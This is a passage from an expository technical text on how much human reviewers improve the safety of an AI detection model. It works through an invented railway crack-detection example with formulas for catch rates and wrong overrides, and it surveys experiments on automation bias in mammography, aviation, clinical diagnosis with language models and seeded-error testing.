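| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.0098 | 0.0118 |
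| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0098 | 0.0198 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.0060 | 0.0196 | 0.0256 |

The first inspector catches nine in ten of the model's misses, but the total number of missed cracks falls by only about 40 per cent. Most of the remaining misses are cracks that the model found and the inspector dismissed. The second inspector catches half of the model's misses but barely changes the total. The third catches 70 per cent of them, but the railway still misses more cracks than it would with the model alone.

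Small values of b matter this much because the model raises 49 correct alarms for every crack it misses, so the inspector has 49 chances to wrongly override an alarm for each chance to catch a miss. Rearranging the formula shows that the check reduces misses only if b is less than x(1 − a)/(1 − x), which is about 0.018 for the first inspector.

The limit becomes tighter as the model improves. If a new version misses one crack in 1,000 and the first inspector's habits stay the same, the total miss rate is 0.0101, about ten times that of the new model alone. A railway that upgrades its model should therefore reconsider whether the inspector may overrule it, because a check that made sense with a poor model can do harm with a better one.

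### How many cracks the model may miss

A developer usually needs the calculation the other way round. If the railway can tolerate a total miss rate of T, and a is greater than b, the model's own miss rate must satisfy:

x ≤ (T − b)/(a − b)

With a target of T = 0.01, the model alone may miss one crack in 100. An inspector changes this as follows:

| a | b | Highest permitted x | Credit compared with no inspector |
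|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 10 times |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 9.1 times |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.053 | 5.3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 1.8 times |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | None |

In the last row, b equals the target, so only a model that never misses a crack would meet it. If b is greater than T, no model is good enough, because even with a perfect one the inspector would dismiss alarms too often and the total would be b.

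In the earlier AMLAS example, an inspector with a 90 per cent catch rate allowed the model to miss one crack in 100 instead of one in 1,000. That calculation left out wrong overrides. If the inspector also dismisses one correct alarm in 2,000, the model may miss only about one crack in 200. If the inspector dismisses one in 1,000, the check no longer justifies allowing the model a higher miss rate.

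The target has to come from an analysis of the whole system. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, start with the accident to be prevented, use a fault tree to trace it back to failures of individual components, and adjust the components' failure rates until the total is tolerable. They list several principles that regulators already use to decide what total is tolerable. One, from French railway law, requires a new technical system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. On the invented railway, the new system would be compared with inspectors who search every image themselves.

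A railway can also change a and b through its procedures. Suppose the railway closes a section as soon as the model proposes it, and nobody may reopen the section until a crew has tested the rail. The inspector then reviews only the "keep open" proposals and cannot dismiss an alarm, so b is close to zero and nearly all of the catch rate counts toward the value of the check.

If the inspector reviews only the proposals to close, a is 1 and the review can only add misses. With x = 0.02 and b = 0.01, the total rises to 0.0298. If the model passes on only its doubtful cases, the result falls in between. For example, if the model is confident about six in ten of the cracks it misses, the inspector never sees those, and the catch rate cannot exceed 40 per cent.

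### Counting the false alarms

So far the calculation has ignored needless closures, which are often the reason for having an inspector. Strigini and colleagues point out that an identical equation describes this kind of error. If the model raises a false alarm on a share f of sound sections, the inspector accepts a share c of those alarms, and the inspector closes a share d of the sound sections that the model would have left open, then:

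total false-alarm rate = f·c + (1 − f)·d

Suppose the inspection train covers 100,000 sections in a year and 100 of them have a dangerous crack. With f = 0.01, the model alone closes 999 sound sections. If the inspector accepts one false alarm in five and wrongly closes one in 1,000 of the other sound sections, needless closures fall to about 299. But with the third inspector (a = 0.3, b = 0.02), missed cracks rise from 2 to 2.56 a year.

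Whether the review has a net benefit depends on how much each type of error costs. The review prevents 700 needless closures. If one missed crack costs as much as 1,000 needless closures, the additional missed cracks cost as much as 560, so the review has a net benefit even though it makes the line more dangerous. This might be acceptable in a cost-benefit analysis but not under a safety target, because T limits missed cracks regardless of what closures cost. The railway should therefore check the miss rate against T first and compare costs only among arrangements that meet it.

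False alarms also affect how people treat real ones. Only 98 of the model's 1,097 alarms are real, or about one in eleven. If the developer makes the model more sensitive, so that it misses only 1 per cent of cracks but raises false alarms on 5 per cent of sound sections, one alarm in 51 is real. If the first inspector then gets used to rejecting alarms and b rises from 0.01 to 0.03, the total miss rate rises from 0.0118 to 0.0307, even though the model misses half as many cracks.

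Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, describe how this can happen with breast X-rays. A correct mark surrounded by obviously false ones loses its value for the reader, and examining the false ones takes time and attention from the rest of the image. People can also err in the other direction. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, people without medical training recalled patients at high rates even when the probability of cancer was near zero. The effect of more false alarms on b should therefore be measured with the people who will do the job.

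### Why the two error rates cannot simply be multiplied

The share of cracks an inspector misses without the model would be the right value for *a* if the two were independent, meaning that the inspector's errors are no more likely in the cases where the model errs. Smith's fault trees multiply probabilities on this assumption. If a display fails once in ten times and the operator errs once in 1,000, the probability of an accident is one in 10,000. The product also omits cases where the operator dismisses a correct warning.

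Independence usually fails because some cracks are hard for both people and models to detect. Suppose 90 per cent of dangerous cracks are clear, 10 per cent are faint, and the model and an unaided inspector examine the images separately.

| Cracks | Share of all cracks | Model misses | Inspector misses | Both miss, as a share of all cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.0225% |
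| Faint | 10% | 15.5% | 55% | 0.8525% |
| All | 100% | 2% | 10% | 0.875% |

Multiplying the model's overall miss rate of 2 per cent by the inspector's 10 per cent suggests that both would miss 0.2 per cent of cracks. They actually both miss 0.875 per cent, more than four times as many, because most of the cracks the model misses are faint and the inspector is bad at finding faint cracks. The inspector therefore catches only 56 per cent of the cracks the model misses, instead of the expected 90 per cent.

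In this example, neither the model nor the inspector influences the other, and their errors are independent within each group of cracks. The difference between 0.875 and 0.2 per cent is the covariance, which measures how far the cracks that are hard for the model are also hard for the inspector. Strigini and colleagues add it to the product of the two error rates. The covariance can also be negative, if the model is especially good at the cracks that people overlook. The combined error rate is then lower than it would be if the errors were independent across all cracks.

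A second cause, which Alberdi and colleagues point out, is that a wrong output can itself make the person more likely to err. The two causes need different remedies, because better training against automation bias doesn't make a faint crack easier to see. Research on breast screening has measured both.

### A reliability model of breast screening

In breast screening, a specialist called a reader examines X-ray images and decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. A computer-aided detection (CAD) tool marks suspicious areas on the images but does not recommend a decision, so it fits the information-only configuration. Strigini and colleagues treated the reader and the tool as diverse redundancy, meaning different components that can do the same job and compensate for each other's errors.

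They chose the more general formula with a and b over the model they first considered, in which the reader and the tool search separately and the reader then judges whether each suspicious area is a cancer. In that model, a cancer escapes the search only if both miss it. They rejected it because readers may not search and judge in separate steps, and because the tool's marks may affect how readers search or judge.

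To show how it works, they invented realistic figures for two groups of cancers:

| Cancers | Share in practice | Tool misses (x) | Reader misses after a tool miss (a) | Reader misses after a correct mark (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% |

With these figures, readers using the tool miss 18.9 per cent of cancers. If developers cut the tool's misses on easy cancers by a factor of ten, the readers' miss rate falls only to 18.7 per cent. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1 per cent, although these cancers are much rarer. The benefit depends on the difference between a and b, which is 4 percentage points for easy cancers and 50 for difficult ones.

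Even if the tool never missed a cancer, readers would still miss 16.6 per cent of cancers, because they would go on dismissing correct marks at the same rate. That figure would fall only if readers dismissed fewer correct marks.

The mix of cases also affects the result. If difficult cancers make up 20 per cent of a trial, readers with the same skills miss 23.5 per cent. The analyst therefore cannot use a trial result directly in a safety calculation for everyday use, and has to estimate x, a and b for each group of cases and weight them by how often each group occurs in practice.

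### What readers did when the tool was wrong

Paul Taylor and colleagues ran a trial of a commercial computer-aided detection (CAD) tool for a British research programme. Fifty readers examined 180 cases, of which 60 were cancers, once with the tool and once without it. On average, the tool made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers recalled. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) then separated the cancers the tool had marked from those it had missed.

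| Cancers | Missed by readers without the tool | Missed by readers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked by the tool | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Missed by the tool | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| All | 24.7% | 24.2% |

The tool missed a quarter of the cancers, so x = 0.25. With a = 0.594 and b = 0.124, the formula gives the observed total of 24.2 per cent. If the readers' errors had been independent of the tool's, the readers would have caught about 75 per cent of the cancers that the tool missed. They caught 41 per cent. Nearly all of this shortfall was also present when the readers worked without the tool, so common difficulty explains most of it in this trial.

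Alberdi and colleagues also calculated that the readers would have missed only 14.3 per cent of the cancers if they had accepted every correct mark and still recalled every cancer they had found unaided. Instead, they ignored some correct marks and missed some cancers that they had caught without the tool. Developers make the same optimistic calculation when they assume that a person and a model will each perform at their best.

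The averages also hid small effects in both directions. When readers changed their decisions about cancers the tool had marked, 147 decisions were better with the tool and 113 were worse. For cancers it had missed, 73 were better and 89 were worse. The absence of marks helped readers assess healthy patients. Of the healthy patients without marks, readers wrongly recalled 9.7 per cent with the tool and 15.5 per cent of the same patients without it.

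A follow-up experiment found that wrong outputs had a larger effect. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) chose 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had missed. Twenty readers from the earlier trial examined the cases with the tool, and 19 other readers with similar experience examined them without it. The researchers then excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the images. Readers with the tool found 61 per cent of the remaining cancers, and readers without it found 73 per cent.

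The difference was greatest for cancers on images where the tool had placed no marks. Readers without the tool caught 54 per cent of these, and readers with it caught 33 per cent. If the two groups were equally skilled, the absence of marks caused this drop. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. But both groups saw the same images, so the difficulty of the cancers cannot account for the difference.

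The readers with the tool had learned in the trial that it rarely missed a cancer, and nobody told them that this set was different. Only ten answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the tool had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found its marks more useful than before. A railway should therefore not count on its inspectors to notice if the model gets worse.

Alberdi and colleagues discuss several explanations for such results. Readers may search an unmarked image less thoroughly. They may take the absence of a mark on a doubtful spot as reassurance. Or they may let a doubtful case pass on first viewing because they know the tool will check it next. Requiring readers to record their findings before they see the marks would help with the first two, but could encourage the third. Telling readers to ignore missing marks would not be enough, since the absence of a mark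 from a good tool is evidence that a patient is healthy.

### Better readers and newer models

Choosing the best people as reviewers may not solve the problem. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the trial with 50 readers and grouped them by how well they distinguished cancers from healthy cases without the tool. With the tool, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers, but the six best found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones.

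This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data, so the result for six readers needs confirmation. The result is still a good reason to measure experts' catch rate while they use the model, because their unaided performance could be misleading where the railway most needs them.

The same paper confirms that the tool was weakest where people needed help, marking 82 per cent of the easy cancers but only 27 per cent of the difficult ones. The paper's tables give slightly different totals for the cancers marked, but this hardly affects the contrast. Alberdi and colleagues suggest tuning such tools to be more sensitive to the cases that people tend to miss, even if average accuracy does not improve. In the crack example, this would mean letting the tool miss more clear cracks, which the inspector usually finds, so that it misses fewer faint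 ones.

Newer models may differ more from people. HospiMedica's *Study Reveals Value of Using Both Human and AI* describes research in which radiologists relied mainly on the brightness and shape of soft-tissue lesions, while deep neural networks used fine details scattered across the image. Using different cues should make some shared errors less likely, but the model and the inspector would still depend on the same photograph, and a wrong output could still influence the person. The figures from the old CAD tool should not serve as estimates of a and b for a modern model, but they do show why independence should not be assumed without a test.

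The catch rate can also change with the instructions people are given. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild statement about the tool's errors did not affect over-reliance, but a stronger warning reduced it. A measured catch rate therefore applies to the combination of model, task, people and instructions that was tested.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

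Waiting for the model's real errors would take too long. With 100 dangerous cracks a year and x = 0.02, the track model misses two a year, and the railway may never learn of those misses. The railway can instead test the inspector with seeded errors. It adds images of known cracks to the inspector's normal work, each with a wrong "keep open" from the model, and counts how many the inspector catches. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way with images of weapons.

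The sample sizes are the same as for the drivers in the section on ISO 26262. If the inspector's true catch rate were only 90 per cent, the probability of catching 29 seeded errors in a row would be 0.9 to the power of 29, or 4.7 per cent. After 29 catches without a miss, the railway can therefore claim a catch rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With 28 catches, the probability would be 5.2 per cent, just above the 5 per cent limit for that confidence level.

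| Catch rate to demonstrate, with 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed with no miss | Seeded errors needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

Aerospace companies already test crack inspectors this way. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* explains that an inspector may have to show, with 95 per cent confidence, at least a 90 per cent probability of detecting a defect of a given size. NASA refers to a method that requires 29 flawed specimens.

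An inspector who is only slightly better than the required standard will probably fail the test. One who catches 95 per cent of errors has a 23 per cent chance of catching all 29. This creates pressure to allow another attempt, which would undermine the result. Given ten attempts, an inspector who catches 90 per cent of errors has a 38 per cent chance of passing at least once. The railway should fix the number of images and the permitted misses in advance, and count every attempt.

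Testing for wrong overrides takes many more alarms, because b has to be so small. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the inspector dismisses no more than one correct alarm in 1,000, the railway needs the inspector to review 2,995 correct alarms without dismissing any. With 98 correct alarms a year, that would take about 30 years. A test with 299 correct alarms and no wrong dismissals shows only that b ≤ 0.01, which leaves no allowance for the model's own misses if the target is T = 0.01. It will often be easier to forbid inspectors to overrule an alarm without physically testing the rail than to prove that they rarely overrule one wrongly.

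If the railway passes both tests, with 29 seeded errors and 2,995 correct alarms, it can use a = 0.1 and b = 0.001. It can then let the model miss up to 9.1 per cent of cracks. The values of a and b each have a 5 per cent chance of being too optimistic, so the railway can be at least 90 per cent confident that both hold.

These claims depend on several assumptions:

- **The seeded errors resemble the real ones.** The best source is cracks that the model missed and another method, such as ultrasound, later found. Artificial cracks may be too easy. Cracks that are invisible on the photographs must also stay in the sample if they can break a rail. The mammography researchers had good reason to exclude invisible cancers when they studied the tool's influence, but a railway that did the same would overstate its catch rate.
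- **The mix of cases matches daily use.** Dong and colleagues make the same demand of tests on models. They also assume that each input is independent of the one before, which consecutive photographs of one stretch of rail may not be. AFGROW notes that a test for a fixed crack size uses only cracks of that size, so a result for long cracks supports no claim about short ones.
- **The inspector behaves as usual.** Inspectors who know that a test is under way, or who meet a wrong proposal every few minutes, will look harder. Alberdi and colleagues suggest planting occasional wrong outputs in readers' normal work to keep them alert to the tool's errors. If this works, the measured catch rate holds only for as long as the railway continues the practice.
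- **The result applies to the people it covers.** If one inspector catches 29 errors, the claim is about that inspector. For a claim about the whole workforce, the railway could test 29 randomly chosen inspectors on one randomly chosen error each, but the average could still conceal a few who catch very little.
- **Each catch is a real one.** The inspector should mark the crack on the image. When Alberdi and colleagues checked which areas readers had marked in the trial, about 13.5 per cent of the correct recalls turned out to rest on a harmless feature. An inspector who closes a section because of a grease stain has not detected the crack beside it.
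- **The model stays the same.** A new version will miss different cracks, so the railway has to repeat the test with new seeded errors.

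## Controlled experiments on people checking or using machine output

In a controlled experiment, researchers decide in advance when the machine will be wrong, so they can measure the catch rate and the wrong-override rate and see what changes them. Psychologists were doing this with simple decision aids by 1990. Others have since done the same with image-recognition models and language models, the kind behind chatbots.

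### Information compared with recommendations

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, had people play air-defence operators who identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. An imperfect computer aid gave each person status information (its identification of the aircraft), a recommendation on whether to engage, or both. When the aid was right, all three forms helped. When it was wrong, performance fell less among people who had only status information than among those who had a recommendation.

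A later experiment put pilots under time pressure. Ice on an aircraft's wing and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite, so a pilot who gets the location wrong can make things worse. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared a status display, which showed where the ice was, with a command display, which showed how to respond. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), an overview of the wider project, describes the set-up. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with wing ice, eight with tail ice and four with no ice. A third of the pilots had no aid. The displays were right 70 per cent of the time.

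The stall rate was 30 per cent without an aid, 18 per cent when the aid gave pilots accurate information and 89 per cent when the information was wrong. At 70 per cent reliability, the average stall rate with the aid is about 39 per cent, so the pilots would have stalled less often without it. If the two aided rates stayed the same, the aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time to match the unaided rate.

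Pilots performed worse than the unaided group when either display was wrong, but Sarter and Schroeder found that the drop in performance was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. They concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues add that a command display may be better when a pilot must react at once, as in a stall. A railway that can hold its trains while an inspector looks at the images needs that speed less.

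Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, also varied the reliability of automated aids, which were right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Eighteen people matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. They worked by hand, with an aid that organised the information, or with one of three aids that recommended pairings. People decided faster with a correct aid than by hand. At 80 per cent reliability, wrong recommendations reduced their accuracy more than wrong information did. At 60 per cent, errors by either kind of aid reduced accuracy. The advantage of plain information thus appeared with the more reliable aids, perhaps because people had stopped checking the recommendations.

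*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. More automation reduced people's workload and improved routine results, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when designers moved from automating the analysis of information to automating the choice of action. That step is roughly the border between the information-only and verified-proposal configurations.

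Most of the failures in that comparison were complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. An inspector who receives a wrong "keep open" has less warning, because the model appears to be working normally.

Griffiths and colleagues tested a failure closer to this one. They had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged whether they would come too close. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. In both groups, it handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and ignored six. Students with the highlighting resolved the ignored conflicts faster. Some highlighted pairs would only pass near each other, so these students had to assess every highlighted pair themselves, which probably kept them in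 practice.

Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using such experiments to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, which they regard as different in kind from a simple one. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested licensed operators in a nuclear control-room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Trained crews with procedures and many other instruments may have ways to notice a failure that a student at a screen lacks. The case for showing people information rather than recommendations is therefore good for a single reviewer with one display, but weaker for a control-room crew.

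### Automation bias

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an inspector fails to search an unmarked image. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine although other evidence contradicts it, as when an inspector confirms "keep open" on an image with a visible crack.

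Skitka, in *Automation*, describes an experiment for NASA in which 80 students did a simplified version of a pilot's work. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map, and pressed buttons when gauges went into the red. Half had a computer aid that announced each event and what to do about it. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

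Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

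The events were easy for people who had no aid, so shared difficulty cannot explain these omission errors. Having the aid raised the share of missed events more than tenfold.

Excessive trust in the aid does not fully explain this either. The aid was right 94 per cent of the time, and the students let it replace their own checking even though they estimated its accuracy at only about 82 per cent. The joystick task may have contributed. According to Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. An inspector who also answers the telephone and writes reports faces the same competing demands.

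Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because they did much better on the 88 events where the aid was right. A company that tracks only total accuracy would count the aid as a success and might never notice that people had almost stopped catching what it missed.

In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. This is a reason to doubt any rule that relies on two reviewers who both see the machine's output first, such as the EU's requirement that two people confirm a face match, unless each reviewer judges separately.

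### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People also miss things because those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for target objects in cluttered artificial images, much as baggage screeners do. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. They had learned that the answer was nearly always "no" and gave up searching sooner. No machine was advising them, so this effect adds to automation bias.

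The inspector on the invented railway faces far rarer targets. Using the figures from the previous section, the model proposes to keep open about 98,900 sections of track a year, of which two, or roughly one in 49,000, have a dangerous crack. An experiment that tested targets no rarer than one in 100 cannot establish the miss rate at that frequency, but it would be rash to assume it is below 30 per cent.

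The effect also weakens the case for adding a reviewer to a good model. Suppose developers halve the share of cracks the model misses, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Because errors are rarer, the inspector lets three in ten of them through instead of one in ten. The share of cracks that both miss then rises from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The inspector figures are invented, but the effect is another reason to repeat the catch-rate test whenever the model improves.

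Haste may be part of the problem. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. People had apparently noticed many of the targets just after pressing "no". In *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found less benefit in a harder task similar to baggage screening. An undo button is easy to add and worth having, but it cannot help with a crack that the inspector never looked at.

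Frequent practice seems to help more. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues gave people short bursts of images in which targets were common and told them whether each answer was right. People then missed fewer targets in the long stretches where targets were rare. A railway could start each shift with a batch of known cracks for the same purpose.

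### Wrong suggestions to doctors

Medical researchers have repeated the older experiments with professionals and with outputs like those of current models. The breast-screening studies in the previous section used a tool that only marked suspicious areas. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead gave 27 radiologists a suggested category for each mammogram to confirm or change. The categories came from BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image is. The suggestions, which supposedly came from an AI system, were right for the first ten images, to let trust build, and then wrong for 12 of the next 40.

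| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to a catch rate, and even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. In the middle column, about a fifth of the ratings were wrong even though the right answer was on the screen, so the readers both followed bad advice and rejected good advice.

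The figures are hard to apply to screening for two reasons. Every reader saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 images they would have misjudged unaided. A wrong BI-RADS category also may not change the patient's care, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step. The difference between the groups is more informative, since they all read the same images. However, the most experienced group had only five radiologists, and the older analysis of breast screening found that a tool could hurt the best readers' performance most. Experience probably helps, but a company should not assume that it will.

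Wrong advice from a language model can mislead doctors in the same way. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with sound advice scored 85 per cent. Since the advice was wrong in only half the cases, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice the 12-point gap between the groups.

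The doctors were free to ignore the advice and had just completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. A language model's errors also differ from those of the older aids. Skitka's aid gave an instruction that people could disprove by glancing at a gauge, whereas a chatbot gives a fluent argument for its mistake, and the doctor has to find the flaw in that argument.

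### Judging before seeing the output

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in animal X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. Recording the first answer did not lengthen the task.

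The formula from the previous section shows why this result is less encouraging than it sounds. Suppose the track model misses 2 per cent of dangerous cracks, and judging first cuts the share of those misses that inspectors let through from 50 to 30 per cent. If judging first also makes inspectors more likely to disagree with the model when it is right, so that they wrongly override just over 1.4 per cent of correct alarms instead of 1 per cent, as many dangerous cracks get through as before. Judging first therefore works best where inspectors are not allowed to cancel the model's alarms.

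Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs intended to make people think, an approach psychologists call cognitive forcing. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement ingredient that would reduce the carbohydrates. Some had to make an initial choice before seeing the simulated AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, the three designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with designs that only displayed the suggestion and an explanation.

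People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a manufacturer that asks its customers which version they prefer will tend to remove the safeguard. These designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Inspectors under time pressure may get around them, for example by typing the same provisional answer every time.

The order has so far mattered less with a language model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 clinicians to diagnose cases with conventional resources or with a specially configured version of GPT. The model gave its opinion either before or after the clinician's, then summarised where the two agreed and differed. Clinicians averaged 85 per cent when the model's opinion came first, 82 per cent when it came second, and 75 per cent with conventional resources. The difference between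 the two orders could be due to chance. The model was good at these cases, and the researchers did not plant errors in its advice, so the trial provides little evidence about which order is better for catching errors.

### Explanations, confidence displays and training

Regulators often expect explanations to help a person check a machine. FDA's fourth criterion, for example, depends on the doctor's ability to review the basis of a recommendation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, tested this with people who judged the tone of reviews and answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. The combined result was no better than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

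Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem among hospital clinicians. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. Unaided, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from a good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation that highlighted parts of the image. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in old people. Predictions from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations that highlighted irrelevant parts of the image reduced the drop to 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Most clinicians did not recognise from these explanations that the model was faulty.

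Explanations can help if they make checking an answer take less effort than redoing the work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help. In a hard maze, checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is much quicker than finding a path. Such explanations reduced how often people accepted wrong answers in hard mazes, but made little difference in easy ones. Similarly, when a model proposes "close", an outline around a crack lets the inspector check that spot. When it proposes "keep open", there is nothing to outline, and the inspector still has to search the whole image. Outlines are therefore most useful for catching false alarms and least useful for catching missed cracks, which are the dangerous errors.

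*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, which suggests that a fluent explanation mostly gives people another reason to agree. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave links to sources, which they could check, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

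Confidence displays are meant to direct people's attention to doubtful cases. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict whether someone earned above a certain income. Seeing the model's confidence led people to trust it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but the joint accuracy of person and model did not improve. People's own knowledge was not different enough from the model's for them to correct it in the uncertain cases.

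A simpler version is a warning flag on uncertain predictions. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare this with withholding those predictions so that the person decides unaided. They argue that the flag is legally safer in Britain, because withholding predictions sends groups with little training data into a separate process. They are unsure whether the flag improves decisions in practice, and note that people struggle to interpret uncertainty.

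The flag also misses errors about which the model is sure. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit when the model gives both outcomes a probability of 50 per cent and zero when it is sure of one. With a threshold of half a bit, the flag appears on every image to which the model gives a chance of between about 11 and 89 per cent of showing a crack. If the model gives a real crack a chance of 2 per cent, no flag appears, and the inspector may find that as reassuring as an unmarked X-ray. To find out whether a confidence display is safe, a company has to measure the catch rate separately on errors about which the model was sure.

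Training has had mixed results. In the experiment with two-person crews, training on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. People had learned to question an instruction, but they had nothing to react to when an announcement was missing. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of general training and still followed wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, however, so the training may have prevented some errors.

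Letting people experience failures looks more promising than warning them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some students saw wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that they could occur. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. For the track model, that would mean training inspectors on cracks it has missed.

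### When a combination beats the better of the two

The comparisons so far have mostly been between people with and without a machine, but a company that already has a good model needs to know whether a person improves on it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, machines alone and the two together. Combinations did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

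What mattered most was who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the machine, the combination tended to beat both. When the machine was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse. Two of the experiments they discuss illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

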